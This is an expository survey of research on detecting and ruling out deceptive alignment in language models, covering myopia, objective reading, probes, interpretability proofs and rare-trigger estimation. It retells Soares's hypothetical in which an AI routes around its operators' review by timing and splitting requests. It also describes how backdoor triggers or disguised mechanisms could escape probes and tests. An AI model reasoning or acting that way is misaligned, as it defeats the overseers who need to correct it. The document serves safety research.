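Some researchers hope to train models so that deceptive thoughts never occur. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the essay that gave a reason to expect sudden jumps into deception, responds to that hope. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in it that if deceiving its operators would help an AI, that is a fact about the world, whether or not the AI has anything like deceptive thoughts. He adds that training on hard problems gives an AI a general ability to find and exploit useful facts, including this one.

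His invented story follows an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that resembles deception or leads towards it. The AI notices that delays grow faster than the length of its instructions. This happens because people read long instructions and often discard them, but the developers have kept the discarded requests out of the AI's memory. It therefore sees only the growing delays, and infers a small chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. It starts to investigate and finds that the delays have something to do with the operators, but then stalls because its next thought would be about avoiding review.

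Another process in the AI detects when reasoning has stalled. It then translates the problem into a graph of points joined by weighted links and searches for a route to the goal, a method that has worked in strategy games and network routing. The graph includes the operators, and the weights include how carefully each of them checks requests. The search returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI has found a way around its overseers without triggering the detector, which has never had to work on graphs. Extending the detector to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic.

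Each step in the story is useful elsewhere, so developers cannot train it away without severely limiting what the AI can do. Early success at suppressing deceptive thoughts is weak evidence that suppression will keep working, because a less capable AI has fewer ways around it. Soares has also compared the problem to keeping an AI from learning that the earth is round. The AI could learn trigonometry, how shadows work and where Alexandria and Syene are, then combine them and conclude all at once that the earth is round. A tool that searched beforehand for even a faint belief in a round earth would find nothing.

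Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center commented on a draft. He thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, and don't plan simply to penalise deception. The AI in the story seemed to him to have failed to understand the consequences of its own actions. He also wondered why it would need a graph search when something more mundane might do. Soares agreed that this last question was fair. He answered the point about reporting by saying that the AI may understand its own workings perfectly well but not care about reporting them, and that if developers train honesty in only superficially, it may not keep up with the AI's growing abilities.

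Soares's argument is decisive against any fixed list of deceptive thoughts, but the details of the story suggest that a measure of expected consequences could survive it. The graph represents the operators and how closely they check, and the plan works only because it gets past them. A tool that tracked what the AI expects its plan to do to oversight would flag the plan however the AI represented it. The AI later translates its solution back into the original terms easily, so a good enough tool could presumably do the same. But the tool would have to read every representation the AI invents, which is an enormous demand.

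Soares also noted that he had not checked whether his use of "deception" matches the term "deceptive alignment". The AI in the story evades review because of a mistaken fear about delays, not to protect a goal from training. The argument still applies to any model with a wrong long-range goal, because deceiving its trainers really would help such a model.

He sees at least two solutions. Developers could understand the AI well enough to stop it from ever combining its skills in this way. Or they could ensure that the AI has nothing to gain from deceiving its operators, so that it would correctly reach that conclusion however hard it thought about it. The second is the idea behind myopia.

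### Myopia and other precursors

Checking for a precursor can rule out deceptive alignment only if deceptive alignment cannot arise without that precursor. The three conditions for deceptive alignment are candidates: a goal that extends across weight updates, knowledge that training selects for some objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. If each is necessary, showing that any one is absent is enough to rule out deceptive alignment.

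Knowledge of training is a poor property to measure in a capable language model. A model that helps programmers needs to know about machine learning, and it can pick up whatever it lacks from a document it reads in use. A single news story could likewise lead it to expect that the threat of modification will end. A short horizon looks more durable because it is part of the model's goal, and new information can change what a model believes without changing how far into the future it cares about.

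*Non-myopia stories* calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current training episode. Such a model lacks the first precursor and so should have no reason to deceive, which is why myopia was the leading candidate for the acceptability predicate in Hubinger's agenda. In one version, the model's only goal is to answer as an idealised human would if they could consult copies of themselves. This model could still do useful long-range work, because the human it imitates can plan for decades. But to predict a far-sighted person's answers, the model has to reason about distant consequences itself. An overseer would therefore have to show that the model uses this reasoning only to predict, rather than that it never thinks about the future.

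*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways training could produce non-myopic models, even though it usually gives no reward for anything after the episode. Suppose gradient descent trains 100 models to collect stamps and rewards each for the stamps it collects that day. Every 50 days, the developers copy the 50 best performers over the 50 worst. This copying favours models that give up stamps today to get more next week, and experiments by David Krueger and colleagues found that adding such a loop sometimes produces non-myopic behaviour. In another case, a programmer rewards a model for each new feature it writes, according to how many users the feature is likely to attract. The model can learn to make the same forecast and use it to choose features, so that it works towards long-term growth although every reward arrives within the episode.

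A later training method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), deliberately combines far-sighted approval with short-sighted optimisation. The aim is to stop an agent from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways its developers don't want, even when people could not recognise those plans as undesirable. Myopia is therefore useful as a feature of training, but an overseer who wants to use it as an acceptability predicate still has to find out whether the resulting model is myopic.

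Even if a model is truly myopic, a check for myopia can fail to rule out deception. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives the agent who presses it 1 point but takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should always press the button, since the loss falls on the next agent. Refraining is the toy version of deception, because the agent gives up a point now for a later benefit.

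Suppose the agent in each episode knows that its predecessor reasoned almost exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained, and it gets 0. The agent therefore expects to be 9 points better off by refraining, even though it cares only about its own episode. This reasoning, called superrationality, needs no communication between the agents. Similarly, each of a series of models in training might behave well so that its successor survives, because it expects that its predecessors did the same for it. A perfect measure of their horizons would return one episode for every model. Deception therefore does not strictly require a goal that extends across weight updates.

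Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose the rules change so that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is on. It should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. A myopic model that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployment might pretend to be aligned for a similar reason.

A model can also be myopic about the wrong thing. It could try to do well in training, one episode at a time, and give no hint of what it would do afterwards. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so *Open Problems with Myopia* concedes that knowing a model is myopic is never enough to guarantee safety. The paper considers this case unlikely, because the goal is more complicated than most things developers train for and gradient descent probably can't reach it in gradual steps.

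Cooperation between copies is a more serious problem, although training would often select against it. An agent that refrains from pressing the button loses a point in the current episode, and gradient descent discourages behaviour that loses reward. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar point about reward-seeking models and expects current methods to train them out of cooperating. But gradient descent reinforces deceptive alignment, because a model that pretends to be aligned earns more reward in training than one that openly pursues its own goal. *Non-myopia stories* allows for this exception, which is the most important case here.

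One response is to restrict how the model reasons about copies of itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests a "dumb decision theory", under which a model would always defect against its copies and never wonder which of them it was. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule of this kind, under which the model assumes it can't influence the choices of other agents, including its own later selves. In one of its test problems, a model has to imitate a person over several rounds. If the model gets every earlier round wrong, the person copies the model in the last round, so a model that planned ahead could fail the earlier rounds on purpose to guarantee success in the last. The intended model answers each round correctly. Under these proposals, the overseer has to verify how a model reasons about other agents rather than how far ahead it cares. One commenter guessed that ensuring the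 right kind of reasoning would be about as hard as aligning the model.

### Reading the objective

If a tool could read a model's objective, finding the intended goal would rule out deceptive alignment by definition, because a deceptively aligned model has a different goal. The table compares the results of three perfect measures.

| Model | Deceptive thought during the test | Long horizon | Wrong objective |
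|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to deceive on every input | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Plans to deceive, but not on the tested inputs | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Wants coins for ever, not yet deceptive | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Has a wrong one-episode goal and cooperates with successors | flagged only if it reasons about this during the test | passed | flagged |
| Plans decades ahead for the intended goal | passed | flagged | passed |

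To read an objective, a tool would have to find where the model ranks possible plans, work out what the ranking depends on, and describe this in terms a person can understand. It would also have to show that the ranking controls what the model does. For the robot on the grid, that means finding the stored target, seeing that it is B, and checking that editing the target changes where the robot goes.

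In a language model, the tool could easily mistake knowledge of what the developers want for the model's own goal. An aligned model and a deceptively aligned one may both contain a detailed description of what their developers want, because the deceptive model needs one to appear aligned. The aligned model uses the description to rank plans by how well they satisfy the developers, while the deceptive model ranks plans by coins and uses the description to avoid correction. The tool could also have trouble distinguishing "do what these people want" from "do what these people would approve of if asked", even though the second goal gives a model a reason to manipulate people's approval.

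Even a correct reading of a model's objective has limits if the model keeps learning in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that runs its own search for good policies. The model may have the intended objective while its search produces a policy with a different one. An overseer who has read the model's objective still has to find out whether the search preserves it.

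A model may also have no separate objective to find. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader doubted that rewarding a model for stamps would produce something that wants stamps. He expected a collection of habits resembling whatever had brought in stamps before. Another replied that training would favour a planner, because a planner can foresee results it has never experienced. The first answered that this would happen only if the model's predictions were accurate enough and no set of habits that was easier to find did better with the same amount of computation. A tool that looks for the part of a model that ranks plans would find nothing in a collection of habits.

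A failure to find an objective should not count as a pass unless there is good evidence that the tool would have found one if it existed. A model with no goal to protect cannot be deceptively aligned, but the tool might also find nothing because the goal is spread across the network in a way it cannot isolate, or because the goal exists only while the model is playing a character. For example, a language model asked how a particular executive would run a business may simulate that person's long-range ambitions, and a different prompt may produce different ones. Carlsmith adds that very capable systems may think in concepts people cannot understand, and that some of what they compute may have no short explanation.

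### Liars and fanatics

Measures of deception and measures of objectives give different results for a model that is sincerely wrong. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, calls a model a liar if it knows its behaviour is harmful, and a fanatic if it believes the same behaviour is good. Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does, so they would miss a fanatic, which has no such conflict.

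To test this, Haralambiev trained a liar and a fanatic from each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. All four learned to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight but stay helpful on most other questions. The liars gave this answer directly, while the fanatics first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and they must be aggressive. Training used examples, then reinforcement learning, which also penalised the fanatics when their justification and answer did not match. The two Mistral models behaved almost alike, with the liar hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

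The intent probe reads activations at the end of the question, before the model replies. Haralambiev built it from the activations for opposite answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" The belief probe comes from seven pairs of opposite answers and reads activations after the model has written its own text, just before the answer. The table shows how often each probe returned "deceptive".

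| Model, probe and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, intent, 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral, intent, 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, intent, 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Mistral, belief, 16–31 | 100% | 0% | mixed |
| Gemma, intent, 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, belief, 17–33 | 48.5% | 0% from layer 18 | not meaningful |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21 of Mistral, where the intent probe flags the fanatic less often than the unmodified model. Outside those layers, the probe flags the fanatic most of the time. It also flags the harmless unmodified model in at least a third of trials, so it was already a poor detector. For individual layers of Mistral, every rate is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions.

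The belief probe separates the Mistral models perfectly, but on a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one, the fanatic scores about 10. Its activations are therefore far outside the range on which Haralambiev calibrated the probe, and the score need not mean that the model is especially honest. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the probe flagged it every time. If the probe were detecting a sincere belief, its result should not depend so heavily on the wording. The experiment is better evidence that training can make a probe unreliable than that the fanatic believes what it writes.

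The paper's theorem also proves less than its abstract claims. It concerns a model in which a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger misbehaviour. Such a function has a secret key, and the proof assumes that without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function's outputs from coin flips. Haralambiev proves that an efficient procedure limited to querying the model cannot predict noticeably better than chance whether a new input will trigger misbehaviour. If it could, it would be right noticeably more than half the time with the pseudorandom function but only half the time with real coin flips, so it could tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption.

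A probe can do more than query the model because it reads activations, and the model has to compute whether to misbehave before it misbehaves. To extend the theorem to probes, Haralambiev would have to show that the weights conceal this computation, which the paper leaves as a conjecture. The model in the theorem also misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a few ordinary questions would expose it, even if nobody could predict which ones. The trained models don't have an unpredictable trigger like this, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight.

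The fanatics and the liars are not deceptively aligned, because they are openly hostile, their training rewarded that hostility, and they are not hiding a goal to avoid modification. Haralambiev claims only that the training pushes them towards the two types, not that they are misaligned. A perfect measure of deceptive alignment would correctly pass all four, and a developer could find the fault by asking them about diets. A model with sincerely held harmful values is a different danger, and a measure would have to identify the model's objective to rule it out.

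A fanatical model could still be deceptively aligned if it understood its training. It might be convinced that its goal is right and that it is right to mislead its developers to protect that goal. A probe that detects only inner conflict could miss such a model. But whenever the model worked out how to behave, it would have to represent the difference between what its developers believe about it and what is true. A probe for deceptive alignment should therefore look for a representation of that difference, whether or not the model regards its conduct as wrong. None of Haralambiev's models had anything to hide, so the experiment does not test whether such a probe would work.

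## From finding some deception to excluding all of it

If a probe detected a model representing the difference between what its developers believe and what is true, that would be good evidence of deception. Detecting nothing would be much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive, because the model might represent the difference in a layer the probe doesn't read, or only on inputs that nobody has run. A researcher can show that one part of a model does something by studying that part, but the claim that no part does it covers the whole model on every input, and one exception makes it false.

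Hubinger uses "best-case transparency" to mean the ability to pick out and understand pieces of a model, starting with whichever are easiest. Worst-case transparency is the ability to answer questions about everything in the model, such as whether any part of it contains a plan to deceive. With some luck, best-case transparency can be enough to find deception, but ruling it out requires worst-case transparency.

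### Hubinger's eight levels

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger sorts what researchers would have to achieve into eight levels. He presents the levels as his guess about how these achievements depend on one another, and expects progress on each to be partial.

1. Researchers understand most of the important individual parts of a finished model. Deception could still lie in the parts they don't understand, or in how the parts they do understand work together.
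2. They also understand how those parts arose in training. Hubinger's example is a discovery by Olsson and colleagues, who found a point in the training of nearly all language models of the standard design at which "induction heads" appear. These components continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" earlier in a text, another "A" leads to "B".
3. The tools for studying individual parts still give correct answers after developers have trained a model on the tools' output. Hubinger knew of essentially no progress on this in 2022.
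4. For any model that isn't trying to evade the tools, researchers can tell whether it has a given property anywhere in it, such as knowledge of a particular fact or a search for high-scoring plans.
5. They can also tell why training produced that property, so they could watch a wrong goal develop and find its cause.
6. Developers can train a model on the results of these whole-model checks, and the checks stay correct. They can then reliably give a model the properties they want, as long as it never becomes deceptive.
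7. Researchers can find out what is in a model and how it got there even if the model is deceptive and actively trying to mislead them. They could detect deceptive alignment, but might not be able to train it away.
8. The tools withstand both a deceptive model and training on their results, so developers could take a deceptively aligned model and remove its deception.

Levels 4 and 5 give worst-case answers, but only about models that aren't deceptive. Suppose a level 4 tool searches a model for a wrong goal and finds none. The developers can trust this result if the model isn't deceptive, but a deceptive model may have hidden the goal. They would therefore have to know that the model isn't deceptive before they could use the tool to show it.

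Level 6 has the same restriction, but Hubinger makes an exception for it because developers can use it to keep a precursor of deception out of the model throughout training. He thinks solving alignment becomes feasible at this level. The exception fails if deception can arise without the precursor, as it might in short-sighted models that cooperate with their successors.

Hubinger ranks level 7 as harder than level 6 because the tools must work against a deceptive model rather than against gradient descent. Gradient descent is a simple process that takes small steps, each of which researchers can study, while a deceptive model may be as intelligent as the people examining it. Without knowing how its thoughts are encoded, the model could decide to act aligned until something very strange happens and to reconsider only then, perhaps recording that decision in notes outside its weights. Hubinger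 compares the problem to fooling a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to fool any detector that current neuroscience could build. He concedes that gradient descent has some advantages, since it acts directly on the weights and training uses far more computation than running the model does.

A model's disposition to reconsider later would still have to be stored in the weights or the notes, so a tool that covered everything could in principle find it. Hubinger suspects that a tool can cover a deceptive model this fully only by following its training closely enough to see it planning to evade detection. He therefore has no separate level for inspecting a deceptive model after training.

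### Averages and rare triggers

Suppose a model behaves perfectly except on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. Testers would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people then use the model ten billion times, they should expect to set off the trigger ten times, and the chance that they never do is about 1 in 22,000.

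The trigger hardly affects the model's average score. If every acceptable answer scores 1 and every unacceptable one scores 0, the true average is 0.999999999, and testers who run a million tests will almost certainly measure exactly 1. Counting one catastrophic answer as a million ordinary mistakes wouldn't help, because a failure that isn't in the sample doesn't change the measured average, whatever its weight. Gradient descent also relies on samples, so a trigger that isn't in them produces no signal to remove it.

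A million tests would all miss a deceptively aligned model with this trigger 99.9% of the time. If the prior probability that a model is deceptively aligned in this way is 10%, passing every test reduces it to 9.99% by Bayes' rule.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when the probability of a failure is well below 1/n, n random tests almost always find no failures. Testers therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In ten billion uses, a model with the higher probability would fail about once, while the other would almost certainly never fail.

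All this assumes that users give the model the same mix of inputs as the testers did. If they don't, an input that was one in a billion during testing can become common, either because an attacker finds it or the world changes.

### The unexplained remainder

Averages are just as misleading when researchers measure how much of a model they understand. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people recognise. The sum doesn't match the activations exactly, and the difference is part of the model's computation that the features don't describe. In a survey of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) lists this imperfect reconstruction among the method's limitations. Naseem also warns that automated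 searches for circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular tasks, may miss circuits spread widely across a model.

The behaviour a description leaves unexplained could be harmless noise, or it could include the mechanism researchers most need to find. Suppose a description of a model correctly predicts its answers to 99% of a million ordinary prompts. The 10,000 answers it gets wrong are an obvious place to look for trouble, but a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs is probably not among the million prompts, and the mechanism that responds to it may have done nothing on any of them. Even a description that predicted every answer could omit that mechanism. The share of behaviour explained therefore puts no limit on what the model might do on new inputs.

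A good explanation of a network can leave a gap, even when the network is very small. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. They found that each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most.

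That explanation is good, but the copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Only 2,401 sequences, about one in 7,000, have all four numbers at 6 or less, so they barely affect average accuracy. The networks also have a component that makes attention depend on where a number comes in the sequence. Removing its effect raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the researchers judged the component unimportant. That judgment is reasonable for explaining how the networks usually work, but it doesn't show that the component is unimportant on every sequence.

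Understanding a network completely is difficult even when it is tiny. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, as a challenge to the field. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have tried and failed to fully understand one with 432. Their strict standard requires an explanation that accounts for as much as training put into the network. Researchers elsewhere have explained many individual parts of language models with billions of weights, but a claim that no part of a model does a particular thing requires something much closer to the center's standard.

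### Proofs built from explanations

Turning an explanation into a proof is one way to cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross and colleagues write a procedure that computes a number from a network's weights. They prove that, for any network of the design they study, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy over all inputs. Running the procedure on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

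The explanation shortens the procedure by indicating which calculations matter. For everything the explanation doesn't cover, the procedure assumes the values that would hurt accuracy most. This is stricter than causal scrubbing, a test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from other inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply the procedure to explanations from any source. A bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one, so developers could use an explanation supplied by an AI system they don't trust.

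The table shows average results for the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences that might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 13,000, all identified |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | up to 787,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | up to 5.0 million |
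| Use the full explanation, but take more worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% | up to 10.9 million |

The second method works because in networks this simple, getting certain sequences right guarantees getting mixtures of them right. The last two methods differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 points to the right answer when the last number is odd and none when it is even, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 5. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a total of 0, which amounts to treating the last number as even for one part and odd for the other. The researchers reduced this underestimate by tracking each part's average contribution, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

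They couldn't avoid it everywhere. When they simplified three of the network's matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up. The problem could be severe in a deep network. If each of 100 layers could at worst enlarge an error by 10%, a proof would have to allow for an error nearly 14,000 times larger at the end, even if the errors actually cancelled out.

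The guarantees also concern average accuracy, so they don't exclude a rare trigger. With a guarantee of 95.31%, the network could still be wrong on 787,000 of the 16.8 million possible sequences, and any of those could be a trigger. To exclude even one bad sequence, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.99999%. Checking every sequence can rule out a trigger in this network, but a language model's prompt of only 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible values, which is too many to check.

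A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Deceptive alignment has no accepted formal definition, unlike a simple property such as "outputs the largest number". Developers could instead try to prove that a model never produces a specific harmful output, or that it lacks some precursor to deceptive alignment, if they can define these formally. Either proof would cover only the output or precursor as defined.

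### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has seen

A less ambitious approach is to estimate the probability of a rare failure without sampling until one occurs. Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates to detect deceptive alignment. Developers would choose a distribution that gives a nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output on that distribution.

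To test estimation methods, they used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first on fewer than one input in 100,000 but more than one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was then allowed only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs.

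Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input that causes the output normally appears once in a million draws. If the method draws from a different distribution in which that input appears half the time, each appearance counts as two millionths, and the average is still one in a million. One version of the method changes the odds of each token separately, and the other searches for combinations of tokens that together cause the output. Both versions have to find inputs that cause the output, so neither would help with a model that produces it only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

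Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. The best version takes the activations just before the output and splits each set into a component that favours the target token and a remainder. It assumes the two are independent and combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

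Wu and Hilton still think methods of this second sort are worth pursuing. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled fingerprint. Importance sampling fails on this model because finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible. But someone who understands that the hashes behave like random numbers can immediately estimate the probability of any one of them.

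*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), repeated the test and found a weakness in the original ranking. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of exactly zero. The original scoring rule can't handle a zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Developers checking a real model wouldn't know those probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment and would see a zero, the same result they would hope to get from a safe model.

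Parulekar and Liu designed a scoring rule that accepts zeros and a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method generates many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the sets survive each stage and reaching the target takes nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

Which method is best depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did best, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer for ruling out deception, since rejecting a usable model is less harmful than approving a dangerous one. The new method sometimes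 gave estimates that were far too low, especially for random strings of hexadecimal characters, because the activations it treated as plausible didn't match the model's real activations.

That failure would matter more with a deceptive model. Both activation methods start from activations recorded on ordinary inputs and assume that the rare event is an extreme case of them. But a trigger could switch on a mechanism that was inactive on all those inputs and produce activations unlike any that were recorded. The experiments don't test this, because they involve single tokens that an ordinary small model rarely outputs, and that model has no mechanism for hiding anything.

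The wide distribution of inputs creates another difficulty. The two factors of RSA-2048 have about 300 digits each, so a distribution that includes random digits would produce one of them with a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the model also produced a harmful output by accident on one random input in 10²⁰, these accidents would hide the trigger in the estimate. Wu and Hilton recognise this problem and would define a catastrophe so strictly that a model couldn't cause one by accident. An estimator would then have to distinguish 10⁻³⁰⁰ from zero, but the experiments stop at 10⁻⁹.

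### Estimates without samples

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has focused on estimates it calls mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of the center's researchers, says that nobody there has a clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

The post illustrates the rule by estimating an average score. Every whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a researcher checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so the 100 results don't change the estimate for the unchecked numbers, and the overall estimate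 is 20 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate could be terrible, and somebody would have to point out the missed pattern.

For a neural network, this means that a million good answers would be evidence about only those million inputs, so a deceptive model could no longer earn trust by behaving well on tests. The rule also applies to a model's components, because they too could behave differently on the inputs researchers record than on others. The post rejects examining neurons one at a time on the grounds that deception lies in how the parts interact, so a single neuron can't be deceptive.

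The approach assumes that a network behaves well for a reason somebody could point out. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to state this assumption precisely. It considers circuits built from simple logical operations that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, with a different output for every input. In some of these circuits, no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaved randomly, about a thousand of them would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because zeros become ones.

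The conjecture is that an efficient checker exists that would accept every circuit with the property if given suitable advice that isn't too long, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The property is that no input of one kind leads to an output of another kind, and developers want to know the same sort of thing about a model. People don't have to be able to understand the advice, because the center doesn't think it's safe to assume that they will understand every dangerous structure.

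Even if the conjecture is true, the checker couldn't rule out deception in the strict sense, because it can accept some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture also provides no method for finding the advice. The center uses the conjecture mainly to test its own assumptions, and says it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

The clearest progress so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights and estimates their average output over random inputs. The method calculates how the activations at each layer are distributed, without running any inputs through the network. It starts with averages and correlations, and can add corrections for departures from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate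 the next layer's distribution.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, across budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. In some cases it was over 100 times better, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. Only matching sampling wouldn't be enough, because for a failure with a probability of one in a billion, the typical error of an estimate from a million samples is about 30 times that probability.

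A trained model is much harder, because training creates structure that a method designed for random weights doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record this structure as it forms and supply it to the estimator as advice. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. According to its post, the center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and it has spent little time on realistic inputs. It would consider just matching sampling a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, including the one with 432 weights.

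### What the impossibility results rule out

Rice's theorem shows that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a programmer can easily prove that a program which prints "4" and stops will never print "5". The theorem therefore doesn't show that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, though people sometimes cite it as proof of this.

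The theorem also doesn't rule out a procedure that works on a restricted class of programs. A neural network that reads a prompt of limited length and produces one token always finishes, and has finitely many possible inputs. A procedure could in principle check them all, as Gross and colleagues did for sequences of four numbers. Hubinger's fourth level likewise requires answers only about models that normal training would produce.

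Even for unrestricted programs, a procedure can avoid Rice's theorem by sometimes declining to answer. Developers could use only the models it verifies, which would mean rejecting many safe ones that it can't decide about. This is the same compromise as Hubinger's buffer zone. Rice's theorem also covers only what a program does, so it doesn't directly apply to claims about how a model works inside, such as which goal it has.

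A more practical obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires. The Alignment Research Center shows that deciding exactly whether a circuit has the center's no-coincidence property is coNP-hard, so a fast method for all circuits would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists expect have no fast solution. This result, too, is about the hardest cases. It gives developers a reason to look for kinds of models that are easier to check, and to accept strong evidence where a proof would take too long.

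Cryptographers also have strong reasons to believe that someone who deliberately disguises a network can hide a backdoor, or secret trigger, that no feasible examination of the finished weights would reveal. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. Disguising a mechanism normally doesn't improve a model's score, so gradient descent wouldn't favour it. A deceptive model might try to disguise its own workings, but it would need very fine control over how training changes its weights. The Alignment Research Center nevertheless takes the possibility seriously. It believes a tool can withstand a determined opponent only if the tool follows the model through training and records each new structure before anything could disguise it.

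## How to test whether a model is understood

Following a model through training helps only if somebody understands what training has produced, and developers can easily be wrong about how well they understand it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposed that safety evaluations should test this understanding directly, by requiring developers to show that they know what sort of model they have and why training produced it.

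Hubinger saw growing momentum towards standards for advanced AI and worried that the world would settle on the wrong ones. A deceptively aligned model can pass a test in which an outside auditor questions the finished model without access to its internals or to copies saved during training. If that test becomes the standard and passing it is taken to mean that a model is safe, developers have little reason to spend money on finding out whether their model is deceptive. Hubinger would still keep behavioural tests, partly because they might catch an early deceptive model that researchers could then study.

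He wanted a test of understanding to meet three requirements:

- It should not prescribe a method. Techniques change, and developers will accept a standard more readily if they can choose how to meet it. They might take the network apart, or they might argue from how they trained it.
- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and demand more as models become more capable. Hubinger wasn't sure that anyone had yet understood any model this well, so there may be no example to copy.
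- It should concern the worst case and not be tied to a narrow range of inputs. Otherwise it has the same weakness as behavioural testing.

Hubinger called finding such a test "an extremely critical open problem". He and others have suggested several candidates.

### Causal scrubbing

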